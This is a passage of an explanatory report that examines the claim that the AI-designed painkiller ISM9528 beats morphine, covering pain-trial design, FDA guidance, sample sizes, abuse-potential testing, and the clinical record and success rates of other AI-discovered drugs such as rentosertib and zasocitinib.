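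Publicity seems to have been at least part of the reason for testing the drug on the company's founder. Insilico Medicine put his participation in the headline of its December release, and news reports also featured it. An anonymous volunteer would have drawn far less attention but would have provided the same half-life and a more trustworthy report of side effects.

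## How controlled trials compare a painkiller with an opioid

To find out whether ISM9528 beats morphine in people, researchers would need to compare the two drugs in patients who are in pain and don't know which one they have received. Vertex Pharmaceuticals ran trials of this kind for suzetrigine (Journavx), a non-opioid pill that the FDA approved in January 2025 for moderate to severe acute pain. It beat a placebo in both Phase 3 trials but did not beat an opioid in either.

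### Turning pain into a number

Patients in these trials rate their own pain, usually from 0 (none) to 10 (the worst imaginable). The FDA's *Development of Non-Opioid Analgesics for Acute Pain* (2026), draft advice to companies, recommends asking how bad the pain is now rather than how much it has eased, because patients may misremember how they felt before. It also discourages scores that combine pain with sleep and daily activity. A sedative could improve such a score by helping patients sleep, even if it did little for their pain.

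Pain changes from hour to hour after an operation, so researchers take many ratings and add up the improvement:

48-hour score = sum of (rating before the drug − rating now) × hours since the last rating

Suppose a patient starts at 7, then reports 5 throughout the first day and 3 throughout the second. The score is 2 × 24 + 4 × 24 = 144. Dividing by 48 hours gives the average improvement of three points. In suzetrigine's Phase 2 trials, researchers calculated the score from 19 ratings per patient, according to the review *Beyond Opioids*.

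Researchers can't leave people in severe pain with only a placebo, so they allow a rescue medicine, which in suzetrigine's trials was ibuprofen. Patients on the placebo tend to take more of the rescue medicine and feel better, which can make the new drug look less useful than it is.

*Suzetrigine, a Non-Opioid NaV1.8 Inhibitor* (Bertoch, D'Aunno, McCoun and colleagues, 2025) replaced every pain rating in the six hours after a rescue dose with the last rating before that dose. If a patient rated their pain 7, took ibuprofen and then rated it 3, the analysis still counted it as 7 for those six hours. This estimates what each drug would do on its own. A second analysis kept the real ratings, which is closer to ordinary care, where patients often take several painkillers.

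Random assignment makes the groups similar, apart from chance differences, in age, anxiety, the surgeon's skill and everything else that affects pain. Blinding keeps patients' expectations similar across the groups. Any remaining difference in average pain scores is probably due to the drugs.

### Suzetrigine against a placebo and an opioid

Suzetrigine holds the Nav1.8 sodium channel closed, so pain-sensing nerves send a weaker signal to the spinal cord. The human brain does not seem to contain the channel, so the drug, unlike morphine, should not act there.

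Vertex used Phase 2 to find the right dose. Patients who took 100 mg and then 50 mg every 12 hours had better pain scores than those on a placebo, but patients on the two lower doses did not clearly do better.

Vertex tested the highest dose in two Phase 3 trials. One included 1,118 patients who had had an abdominoplasty (tummy tuck), and the other included 1,073 who had had bunion surgery, according to the review *Suzetrigine*. All had rated their pain at 4 or more after the operation. About two-fifths received suzetrigine, two-fifths received 5 mg of the opioid hydrocodone with 325 mg of paracetamol every six hours, and the rest received a placebo. Vertex announced the average scores in January 2024.

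| | Abdominoplasty | Bunion surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 70.1 | 70.6 |
| Suzetrigine | 118.4 | 99.9 |
| Hydrocodone with paracetamol | 111.8 | 120.1 |
| Suzetrigine compared with placebo, average per hour | 1.0 point better | 0.6 points better |
| Suzetrigine compared with hydrocodone, average per hour | 0.1 points better | 0.4 points worse |

Patients on the placebo improved by about 1.5 points on average, which shows how much of the relief in such a trial does not come from the drug. Suzetrigine's advantage over the placebo was very unlikely to be due to chance. Allowing for the margin of error, that advantage was between 0.7 and 1.3 points after abdominoplasty and between 0.3 and 0.9 points after bunion surgery.

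These are small differences on a ten-point scale. Bertoch and colleagues count a two-point drop as meaningful to an individual patient, but argue that a smaller average difference between groups can still be worthwhile. That is reasonable, because an average difference of one point could mean that half the patients got two points of extra relief and the rest got none.

Suzetrigine did about as well as hydrocodone after abdominoplasty but worse after bunion surgery. According to *Clinical Efficacy and Safety Profile of Suzetrigine*, hydrocodone did significantly better after bunion surgery when the researchers estimated each drug's effect alone. Mark Ebell, an editor at *American Family Physician*, summarised the trials as finding no significant difference between the two drugs, but for bunion surgery that is true only of the analysis that included the effect of ibuprofen.

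According to the same review, Vertex had not set a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of relief that would still count as "no worse". The trials therefore can't show that suzetrigine is as good as hydrocodone, even after abdominoplasty. The FDA still approved suzetrigine because a new painkiller doesn't have to beat an opioid.

The hydrocodone was also a fairly weak comparator. By the usual conversion tables, 5 mg of hydrocodone is equivalent to about 5 mg of morphine taken by mouth, or less than 2 mg injected. Leaving aside the paracetamol, each dose was roughly a sixth as strong as the conventional 10 mg injection of morphine. If Zhavoronkov meant an injection of that size when he compared ISM9528 with morphine, he was comparing it with a much stronger opioid dose than the one suzetrigine was tested against.

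*From ion channel biology to clinical practice* reports that fewer patients felt sick or vomited on suzetrigine than on hydrocodone in both trials, although hydrocodone worked faster after abdominoplasty. The trials may understate the benefit of avoiding an opioid because they excluded people with sleep apnoea, whose breathing an opioid can dangerously slow, and people with recent signs of addiction.

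ASRA's *Suzetrigine as a Non-Opioid Analgesic* (2025), a critique from a society of anaesthetists who specialise in nerve blocks, notes that Vertex funded the research and that patients received other pain treatments around the operation. Those who had bunion surgery, for instance, had a continuous nerve block until early the next morning. These treatments are a good reason to be careful about applying the results to hospitals that treat pain differently. They cast less doubt on the comparison between the drugs, because all the groups were eligible for the same treatments and patients received no painkillers between the end of the block and their first dose.

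A third study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the patients' relief came from the drug. *Suzetrigine, a NaV1.8 Inhibitor as a Novel Approach for Pain Therapy* reports that 256 patients took suzetrigine for up to 14 days and 83.2% rated it favourably. But they could also take ibuprofen and paracetamol, and most acute pain fades within two weeks, so many of them might have rated a placebo favourably too.

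Researchers also can't safely use a comparison group from another trial. Hydrocodone with paracetamol scored 120.1 in suzetrigine's bunion trial but 94.4 in Vertex's later bunion trial of VX-993. If Insilico compared its patients with morphine patients from an older trial, a gap of that size could easily make ISM9528 look better or worse than it was.

### Chronic pain and the FDA's draft guidance

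Suzetrigine's results in chronic pain are less convincing. In a diabetic nerve pain trial that Vertex reported in December 2023, pain ratings fell by about 2.3 points on the highest dose and 2.1 on pregabalin. The trial had no placebo group, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop either drug caused.

A year later Vertex reported a trial in sciatica, pain that runs down the leg from a compressed nerve. Pain ratings fell by about 2.0 points on both suzetrigine and the placebo. Vertex could still say the trial met its main goal, because that goal was improvement from the patients' starting ratings. The company went on to Phase 3 in diabetic nerve pain, but it does not seem to have reported results by early December 2026.

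In September 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on such trials, *Development of Non-Opioid Analgesics for Chronic Pain*. The nonbinding draft covers Phase 3 trials of prescription drugs. Its main topics, according to the FDA's announcement, are which pain conditions an approval can cover, how to design the trials, how to show that a drug reduces opioid use, and how to use statistics, patients' ratings and faster review.

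In May 2026 the FDA issued a revised draft, *Development of Non-Opioid Analgesics for Chronic Pain*. Under this draft, a company normally needs at least two trials. At least one should be randomised and blinded and aim to show that the drug is better than a placebo, a lower dose or another painkiller. Treatment usually lasts 12 weeks, and the main result is the change in patients' daily pain ratings, averaged over a week.

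In its revised draft, the FDA is wary of trials meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. Approved painkillers sometimes fail to beat a placebo, so two drugs can produce equal pain scores because neither worked. The FDA recommends adding a placebo group to rule this out. The trial of suzetrigine for diabetic nerve pain had no placebo group, so equal falls in pain on the two drugs are weak evidence that either works.

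Companies can also use a withdrawal design. Everyone takes the drug at first, and researchers then randomly assign those who improved to continue or to switch to a placebo. The National Center for Health Research, an American non-profit, opposes the design in its comments on the draft and had earlier objected to its use in opioid trials. The FDA accepts it as a possible second trial but acknowledges serious limits. The result applies only to people who responded to the drug and tolerated it. Patients may also notice when a drug that affects the brain is taken away, which could well happen with ISM9528.

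A company can sometimes need fewer trials if it shows that two conditions share a cause and that its drug acts on that cause. To use this route for ISM9528, Insilico would have to tell the regulator what Target Z is and explain its role in pain, though it could do so confidentially.

### What a trial against morphine would have to fix

Insilico's main goal for ISM9528 is acute pain, Foster reported, so the natural trial would compare it with morphine after surgery. The result would depend heavily on the dose of morphine. A fixed low dose would favour ISM9528, while a very high one would cause so much drowsiness and nausea that many patients might drop out. The fairest approach is probably to let staff adjust the dose for each patient, as they would in ordinary care, within limits set in advance.

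The researchers would also have to choose between swallowed and injected morphine. Morphine is weaker when swallowed, so a new drug could beat 10 mg by mouth much more easily than 10 mg by injection. If they chose the injection, each patient would need both a capsule and an injection, one of them a dummy, to keep the trial blind. Some patients would still guess correctly because morphine made them itchy or sleepy. Researchers can ask patients at the end which drug they think they had, and check whether the guesses affected the ratings.

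The result may also depend on the type of pain. After wisdom tooth removal, anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen often relieve pain better than standard doses of opioids. Beating morphine in dental patients would therefore be weak evidence that a drug would beat it for a broken hip. For a drug with a new mechanism, the FDA expects successful trials in more than two groups of patients with different kinds of acute pain before it grants a general approval.

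The comparison also depends on when pain is measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one morphine injection lowers pain by 4 points for four hours, and one capsule of ISM9528 lowers it by 2 points for 12 hours.

| Treatment over 12 hours | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One morphine injection | 4 points × 4 hours | 16 |
| One capsule of ISM9528 | 2 points × 12 hours | 24 |
| Morphine every four hours | 4 points × 12 hours | 48 |

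The ISM9528 capsule does better than a single morphine injection on the 12-hour score, although morphine relieved twice as much pain while it lasted. When morphine is given every four hours, as a hospital might give it, ISM9528 does much worse. ISM9528 seems to stay in the blood much longer than morphine, so a trial that gives single doses and measures pain over a long period could misleadingly favor it.

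Finally, Insilico would have to choose between a superiority trial and a non-inferiority trial. Supporting the headline claim that Al Nowais reported, "more effective than morphine", would take a superiority trial, in which patients on ISM9528 report clearly less pain than patients on morphine. A non-inferiority trial would test whether ISM9528 relieves nearly as much pain, say within one point, and causes fewer harms. Doctors might find the second trial more useful, because a pill that fell half a point short of morphine but did not slow breathing would be a major advance.

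The FDA has a standard for such claims in a drug's labelling. If a drug removes the need for an opioid in a significant number of patients who would routinely need one, the label may describe its pain relief as "comparable to or better than the comparator opioid". The company needs at least two well-controlled trials to support that claim.

### How many patients it would take

The number of patients depends on how much individual ratings vary and how small a difference the researchers want to detect:

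patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the trial detects the difference if it is real. With a standard deviation of 2.5 points and a difference of one point, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 6.25, or about 98 patients per group.

| True difference between the drugs | Patients per group |
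|---|---|
| 2 points | 25 |
| 1 point | 98 |
| 0.6 points, like suzetrigine's lead over placebo after bunion surgery | about 270 |
| 0.4 points, like hydrocodone's lead over suzetrigine there | about 610 |

To detect half the difference in pain relief, a trial needs four times as many patients. This makes it much harder to compare two working painkillers than to compare one with a placebo, since two working drugs are likely to have more similar effects.

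The same formula gives 98 patients per group for a non-inferiority trial with a one-point margin, assuming the two drugs work equally well. Adding a placebo group of the same size brings the total to 294. If 15% of patients dropped out and the researchers could not use their results, the trial would need to recruit about 116 per group, or 348 in all. That is an ordinary size for a Phase 2 trial, and a company that has licensed drugs to Eli Lilly could easily afford it. But healthy volunteers can't replace these patients, so the trial will probably have to wait until ISM9528 has completed Phase 1.

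### Testing for addiction

In the December version of its claim, Insilico Medicine said that ISM9528 relieves pain without morphine's risk of addiction. The FDA's *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017) describes how a company would test that. The company would first establish whether the drug acts in the brain, as nearly all drugs that people abuse do. Insilico promoted ISM9528 in its July announcement as a drug that enters the brain, so it would almost certainly need testing.

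Researchers start by checking whether the drug binds to any of dozens of sites in the brain, including the receptors for opioids, dopamine and cannabis. They then test it in animals. In a self-administration study, a rat can press a lever to receive the drug through a tube in a vein. If the rat presses much more often for the drug than for a dummy solution, people will probably find the drug rewarding too, according to Labcorp's *Abuse liability assessments*. In a presentation, the FDA called this test the "gold standard" among those done before human studies.

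In a drug discrimination study, researchers train rats to press one lever after a dose of a known drug of abuse, such as morphine, and another after a dummy dose. If the rats press the morphine lever when given the new drug, the drug probably feels like morphine to them. In another type of study, researchers give animals the drug for weeks, stop it suddenly and look for withdrawal. Withdrawal alone is not a sign of addiction, since antidepressants can cause it too.

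If these studies or the early human trials raise concerns, the company usually has to test the drug on people who already use drugs recreationally. They take the new drug, a placebo and a known drug of abuse on separate days, without knowing which is which, and rate how much they like each one. Volunteers without that experience would be less able to recognise a drug that others might seek out.

A recent example is cebranopadol, a painkiller that acts partly through the mu-opioid receptor. In September 2026 its developer, Adneuris, presented data suggesting that it has less potential for abuse than the opioid oxycodone, according to The Biotech Times' *Adneuris presents Phase 3 and abuse-potential data for cebranopadol* (2026). The comparison is useful, but a drug with less abuse potential than oxycodone could still have a substantial amount.

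No addiction study of ISM9528 seems to have been published. Insilico Medicine did not mention self-administration, drug discrimination or withdrawal in its November notice. This is normal at such an early stage. The FDA advises companies to wait to run these studies until they know the dose patients will take, usually after Phase 2, because tests at the wrong dose may have to be repeated.

The claim of no addiction risk therefore rests mainly on the drug not being an opioid. That makes an opioid-like addiction less likely, but the FDA warns that drugs with new mechanisms can carry unrecognised risks of abuse. Suzetrigine's makers had a better argument at approval, because its target seems to be absent from the brain and neither animal studies nor patients' side effects had pointed to addiction. Insilico could strengthen its case now, without naming Target Z, by publishing whether ISM9528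 binds to the receptors involved in known addictions.

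## Patient trials of other drugs designed with AI

No patient in pain has yet taken ISM9528, so part of its credibility comes from Insilico designing it with AI. If AI-designed drugs succeeded in patients more often than other drugs, that would be a reason to expect more of ISM9528 than its animal tests alone justify. A few AI-designed drugs have reached large trials, including Insilico's rentosertib.

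### How Insilico arrived at rentosertib

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Without treatment, half of patients die within two to three years. Two drugs that slow the disease but don't stop it, nintedanib and pirfenidone, have been sold in the United States since 2014. The FDA approved a third, nerandomilast, in October 2025.

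*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how Insilico found the target. The company gave PandaOmics measurements from patients' tissue, along with papers, grant applications and trial records. It limited the search to kinases, a family of enzymes that chemists already know how to block, and filtered the results for novelty. TNIK ranked first.

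Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, and earlier papers had linked it to several of the signals that drive scarring. Only the proposal to target it in IPF was new. Target Z may likewise have been studied before and be new only as a target for pain.

The team also trained its target-finding models on data from before a certain date and checked whether they predicted the targets that drug companies later pursued. A model could do well on this test just by predicting which targets would become popular, even if drugs aimed at them didn't work.

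The team started from published crystal structures of TNIK and used Chemistry42 to design molecules that would fill a particular pocket in the enzyme. The first compounds bound tightly, but liver extracts broke them down quickly, they barely dissolved, and they interfered with enzymes that clear other medicines. Another round of design aimed at these faults produced rentosertib about 18 months after the search for a target began.

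Rentosertib also blocks several other kinases involved in scarring, though less strongly than TNIK. So if it helps patients, that will be good evidence for the molecule but slightly weaker evidence that PandaOmics picked the right target.

### The Phase 2a trial

Insilico Medicine tested rentosertib in 71 patients at 22 sites in China, after a Phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people. The patient trial, described in the company's *AI Meets IPF*, was randomised, double-blind and placebo-controlled. For 12 weeks, 18 patients took 30 mg once a day, 18 took 30 mg twice a day, 18 took 60 mg once a day, and 17 took a placebo.

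The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 mL in those on the placebo, a difference of about 119 mL. A gain of that size in 12 weeks would be remarkable, because in the trials that led to nintedanib's approval, patients on that drug were roughly 110 mL ahead of the placebo group after a year.

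It could also be luck. The margin of error was 87.5 mL for the 60 mg group and 95.9 mL for the placebo group, which gives a rough margin for the difference between them:

margin = √(87.5² + 95.9²) ≈ 130 mL

The true effect could therefore be anything from a benefit of about 250 mL to a loss of about 11 mL. This simple calculation doesn't adjust for differences between the patients, but it shows how little we can conclude from a trial of this size. The measurements were also noisy. Two patients' readings changed by more than 600 mL between screening and the start of treatment, five times the apparent benefit.

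The 60 mg result was also the best of three. When researchers test several doses and highlight the best result, chance has probably helped it. Another group took the same daily total split into two equal doses and improved less. Perhaps the drug needs a high peak in the blood to work, or perhaps the 60 mg group did better by chance.

The blood tests offer some reassurance about the lung capacity results, because they don't depend on how hard patients blow. Levels of a protein involved in making collagen, the main material of scars, fell most in the 60 mg group, and patients with larger drops tended to gain more lung capacity. But the researchers measured many proteins and treated this part of the study as exploratory.

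Side effects were manageable. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose lung specialist led the trial, reports that diarrhoea and abnormal liver function each occurred in 14.8% of patients, which would be eight of the 54 who took the drug. Both cleared up when patients stopped taking it.

About half the patients were also taking nintedanib or pirfenidone. Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who had no part in the study, said in Saintsing's *Machine learning drives progress in fibrosis treatment* that he saw no sign that rentosertib added anything to those drugs. Insilico Medicine interprets the same data more favourably and reports a similar trend with and without them. Neither interpretation is secure, because splitting the groups in half leaves about nine patients in each and widens the margin of error to more than 180 mL. Whether rentosertib adds any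 benefit matters commercially because doctors will usually want to add a new drug to the existing ones, which are about to become cheap.

Cruwys also noted that Insilico's software drew on much the same datasets and pathways as the rest of the industry, and that Insilico then used the same animal models. Most IPF drugs developed that way have failed in later trials.

Insilico has nevertheless made bolder claims for the drug. In September 2026 it announced that the predicted biological age of patients on rentosertib had fallen by about three years on average, according to Vincent (2026), in *Insilico's co-CEO hopes 'we might have a chance to stop biological aging'*. The company's shares rose 11%. The predictions come from software that estimates age from markers in the body, and a lower estimate doesn't show that anyone will live longer or stay healthier. As with the morphine comparison, the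 company publicised a substitute measure well before it had results on the outcome patients care about.

### The Phase 3 trial

Two days after that announcement, Insilico Medicine (2026) reported the first dose in a Phase 3 trial. The company had earlier planned to discuss a Phase 2b trial with regulators but seems to have gone straight to the larger trial. According to Drug Target Review, 320 patients across China will take rentosertib or a placebo once a day for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors will know which.

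If the trial splits the patients equally and the readings vary as much as before, the margin of error should shrink from 130 mL to about 43 mL. An advantage of 119 mL would then be well outside it. Readings may vary more over a year than over 12 weeks, but the trial should still show whether the Phase 2a result was mostly luck.

Insilico enrolled about eight patients a month in Phase 2a. At that pace, enrolling 320 would take more than three years. Even if a larger network of hospitals recruited everyone within a year, the last patient would finish in the autumn of 2028. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

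*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes a smaller American trial, planned for 60 patients, with a similar design to the Chinese Phase 2a study. The trial could show earlier whether the result holds outside China, but at that size it would have much the same margin of error.

### Drugs from other companies

Takeda's zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has the strongest results of any drug that people commonly describe as AI-designed. It blocks TYK2, an enzyme that relays inflammatory signals. In a trial, Takeda compared it directly with deucravacitinib, Bristol Myers Squibb's pill for the same target. Stein Gold (2026), the trial's principal investigator, reported in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib.

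Takeda's application to the FDA for its psoriasis drug is based on Phase 3 results from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

A trial like this would justify the words "more effective than morphine". But AI deserves only part of the credit for zasocitinib. Nimbus Therapeutics, which sold the drug to Takeda, designed it with the software company Schrödinger. They relied mainly on physics-based simulations of how tightly a molecule binds, like the ones in Chemistry42 that turn one molecule into another. Bristol Myers had already shown that blocking the drug's target, TYK2, clears psoriasis. Stein Gold attributes zasocitinib's lead to its greater selectivity and longer-lasting effect, both properties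 of the molecule.

Recursion, an American company, used AI to find a disease that an existing compound might treat. Its software compares images of healthy and diseased cells and looks for compounds that make the diseased ones look normal. It matched the compound REC-994 to cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. In a year-long Phase 2 trial of 62 patients, the drug was safe and scans showed signs of a benefit. Longer follow-up did not confirm the benefit, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Drug Discovery*, count it among the field's setbacks. The drug was a fair test of whether software can predict which diseases a compound will treat, but it is weak evidence about AI chemistry because no AI designed the molecule.

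Exscientia, a British company that Recursion later bought, and the Japanese drugmaker Sumitomo designed DSP-1181 to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder. They stopped developing it after Phase 1 despite a favourable safety record, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*.

| Drug | What the software did | Target or use already established? | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
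| Rentosertib | ranked targets and proposed molecules | no | in Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib | mainly simulated how tightly molecules bind | yes | under FDA review |
| REC-994 | matched an existing compound to a disease | no | dropped after Phase 2 |
| DSP-1181 | proposed molecules | target known | dropped after Phase 1 |

Four drugs are too few to establish a pattern, and these four were not a random sample. Establishing a pattern requires counting all the AI-discovered drugs that have reached human trials.

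### Success rates by phase

The newest count comes from IQVIA, which runs clinical trials and sells data to the drug industry. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) compares small companies' AI-enabled programmes with other programmes at similar companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. In Phase 2, they did about as well as the other programmes. Too few had finished Phase 3 to analyse.

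IQVIA checked that each programme had used AI instead of relying on companies' descriptions, which makes its comparison more trustworthy than earlier ones. But Roland's summary describes the number of programmes only as relatively small, and it doesn't give the Phase 1 rate for the comparison group. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target. Only a handful used it for both the target and the molecule, as Insilico did for rentosertib and ISM9528. The 75% therefore mostly reflects work on known targets, which is a different and probably easier task.

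A 2024 analysis by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) does give its numbers. BCG advises drug companies and has a business interest in their adopting AI. Meier, Markey and van Langen, in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, present the analysis as a first look at the pipelines of companies built around AI. The results below are from *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, and the ranges show what the true rate could be at 95% confidence.

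| Phase | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% |

BCG defined "AI-discovered" broadly, so its 75 drugs included vaccines, old drugs with a new use, and conventionally designed drugs aimed at a target that AI had found. REC-994 and rentosertib would both qualify, although their developers used software in very different ways.

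BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports a favourable comparison by PitchBook, an investment-data firm, of the 40% success rate in Phase 2 with an industry average of 29%. With only ten trials, the gap is about one success. If AI had no effect and the true rate were 29%, four or more of the ten would still succeed about a third of the time.

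The Phase 1 result is harder to attribute to chance, since the industry's usual rate is 40% to 65%. The comparison may still be unfair. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection from Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where unexpected problems in Phase 1 are less likely anyway. IQVIA's comparison accounts for company size but perhaps not for this difference.

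### What AI seems to have changed

These figures could mean that AI gives companies better molecules sooner, or that it speeds up the early steps while the biology of the disease still decides whether the drug works. Both could be true, because Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 mostly tests whether acting on the target treats the disease. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* argues that one would expect a high success rate in Phase 1 and an ordinary one in Phase 2 if AI had improved the chemistry without making the biology more predictable.

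A drug can pass Phase 1 in healthy volunteers even if its target has nothing to do with the disease. Better choice of targets, which PitchBook suggested as a possible reason for the high Phase 1 success rate, therefore seems unlikely to be the main one.

Better molecules would improve a painkiller's chance of approval, but by less than they would for most drugs. In the trade association's figures for 2013–2022, 40% of new pain drugs passed Phase 1 and 0.7% reached approval. If IQVIA's figure of 75% passed Phase 1 and success rates in later phases stayed the same, only 1.3% would reach approval. Even if every drug passed Phase 1, only about 1.7% would reach approval, because most pain drugs that fail do so in later phases.

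The strongest reason to doubt the pessimistic reading is that the evidence is old. Insilico picked TNIK in 2019, and other drugs with Phase 2 results also date from years ago. AI has improved enormously since then, and the software that picked Target Z may be much better at biology than the software that picked TNIK. Published success rates won't reflect any such improvement for several years. For now, the evidence supports a benefit in speed and probably in the quality of molecules, but it is still unclear whether AI chooses better targets.

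### Why a lung result says little about pain

If rentosertib succeeds in Phase 3, Insilico will have shown that it can develop a useful medicine from a target and a molecule of its own. That would be a good reason to take its other candidates more seriously, but it would not show that Target Z matters for pain. Pfizer has made a good heart drug, but its FAAH blocker still did not work in arthritic knees.

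PandaOmics also had better tissue data for IPF than is available for chronic pain. Surgeons remove diseased lung tissue in biopsies and transplants, so the software could compare it directly with healthy lung tissue. Human nerve tissue is much scarcer, so a method that finds the right protein in a scarred lung could easily miss the right one in chronic pain.

Pain trials also differ from IPF trials in that patients rate their own pain and often improve on a placebo. In IPF trials, a machine measures lung capacity, and patients rarely get better on a placebo.

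BEN-2293, an eczema ointment from the British company BenevolentAI, is a closer precedent than rentosertib. The company used AI to choose the drug's targets, the Trk receptors. One of these receptors responds to nerve growth factor, the protein that tanezumab blocks. The company hoped to relieve itch, which travels along sensory nerves, as pain does, and which patients also have to rate for themselves. In a 2023 Phase 2a trial, the ointment was safe but reduced neither itch nor inflammation more than a placebo did.
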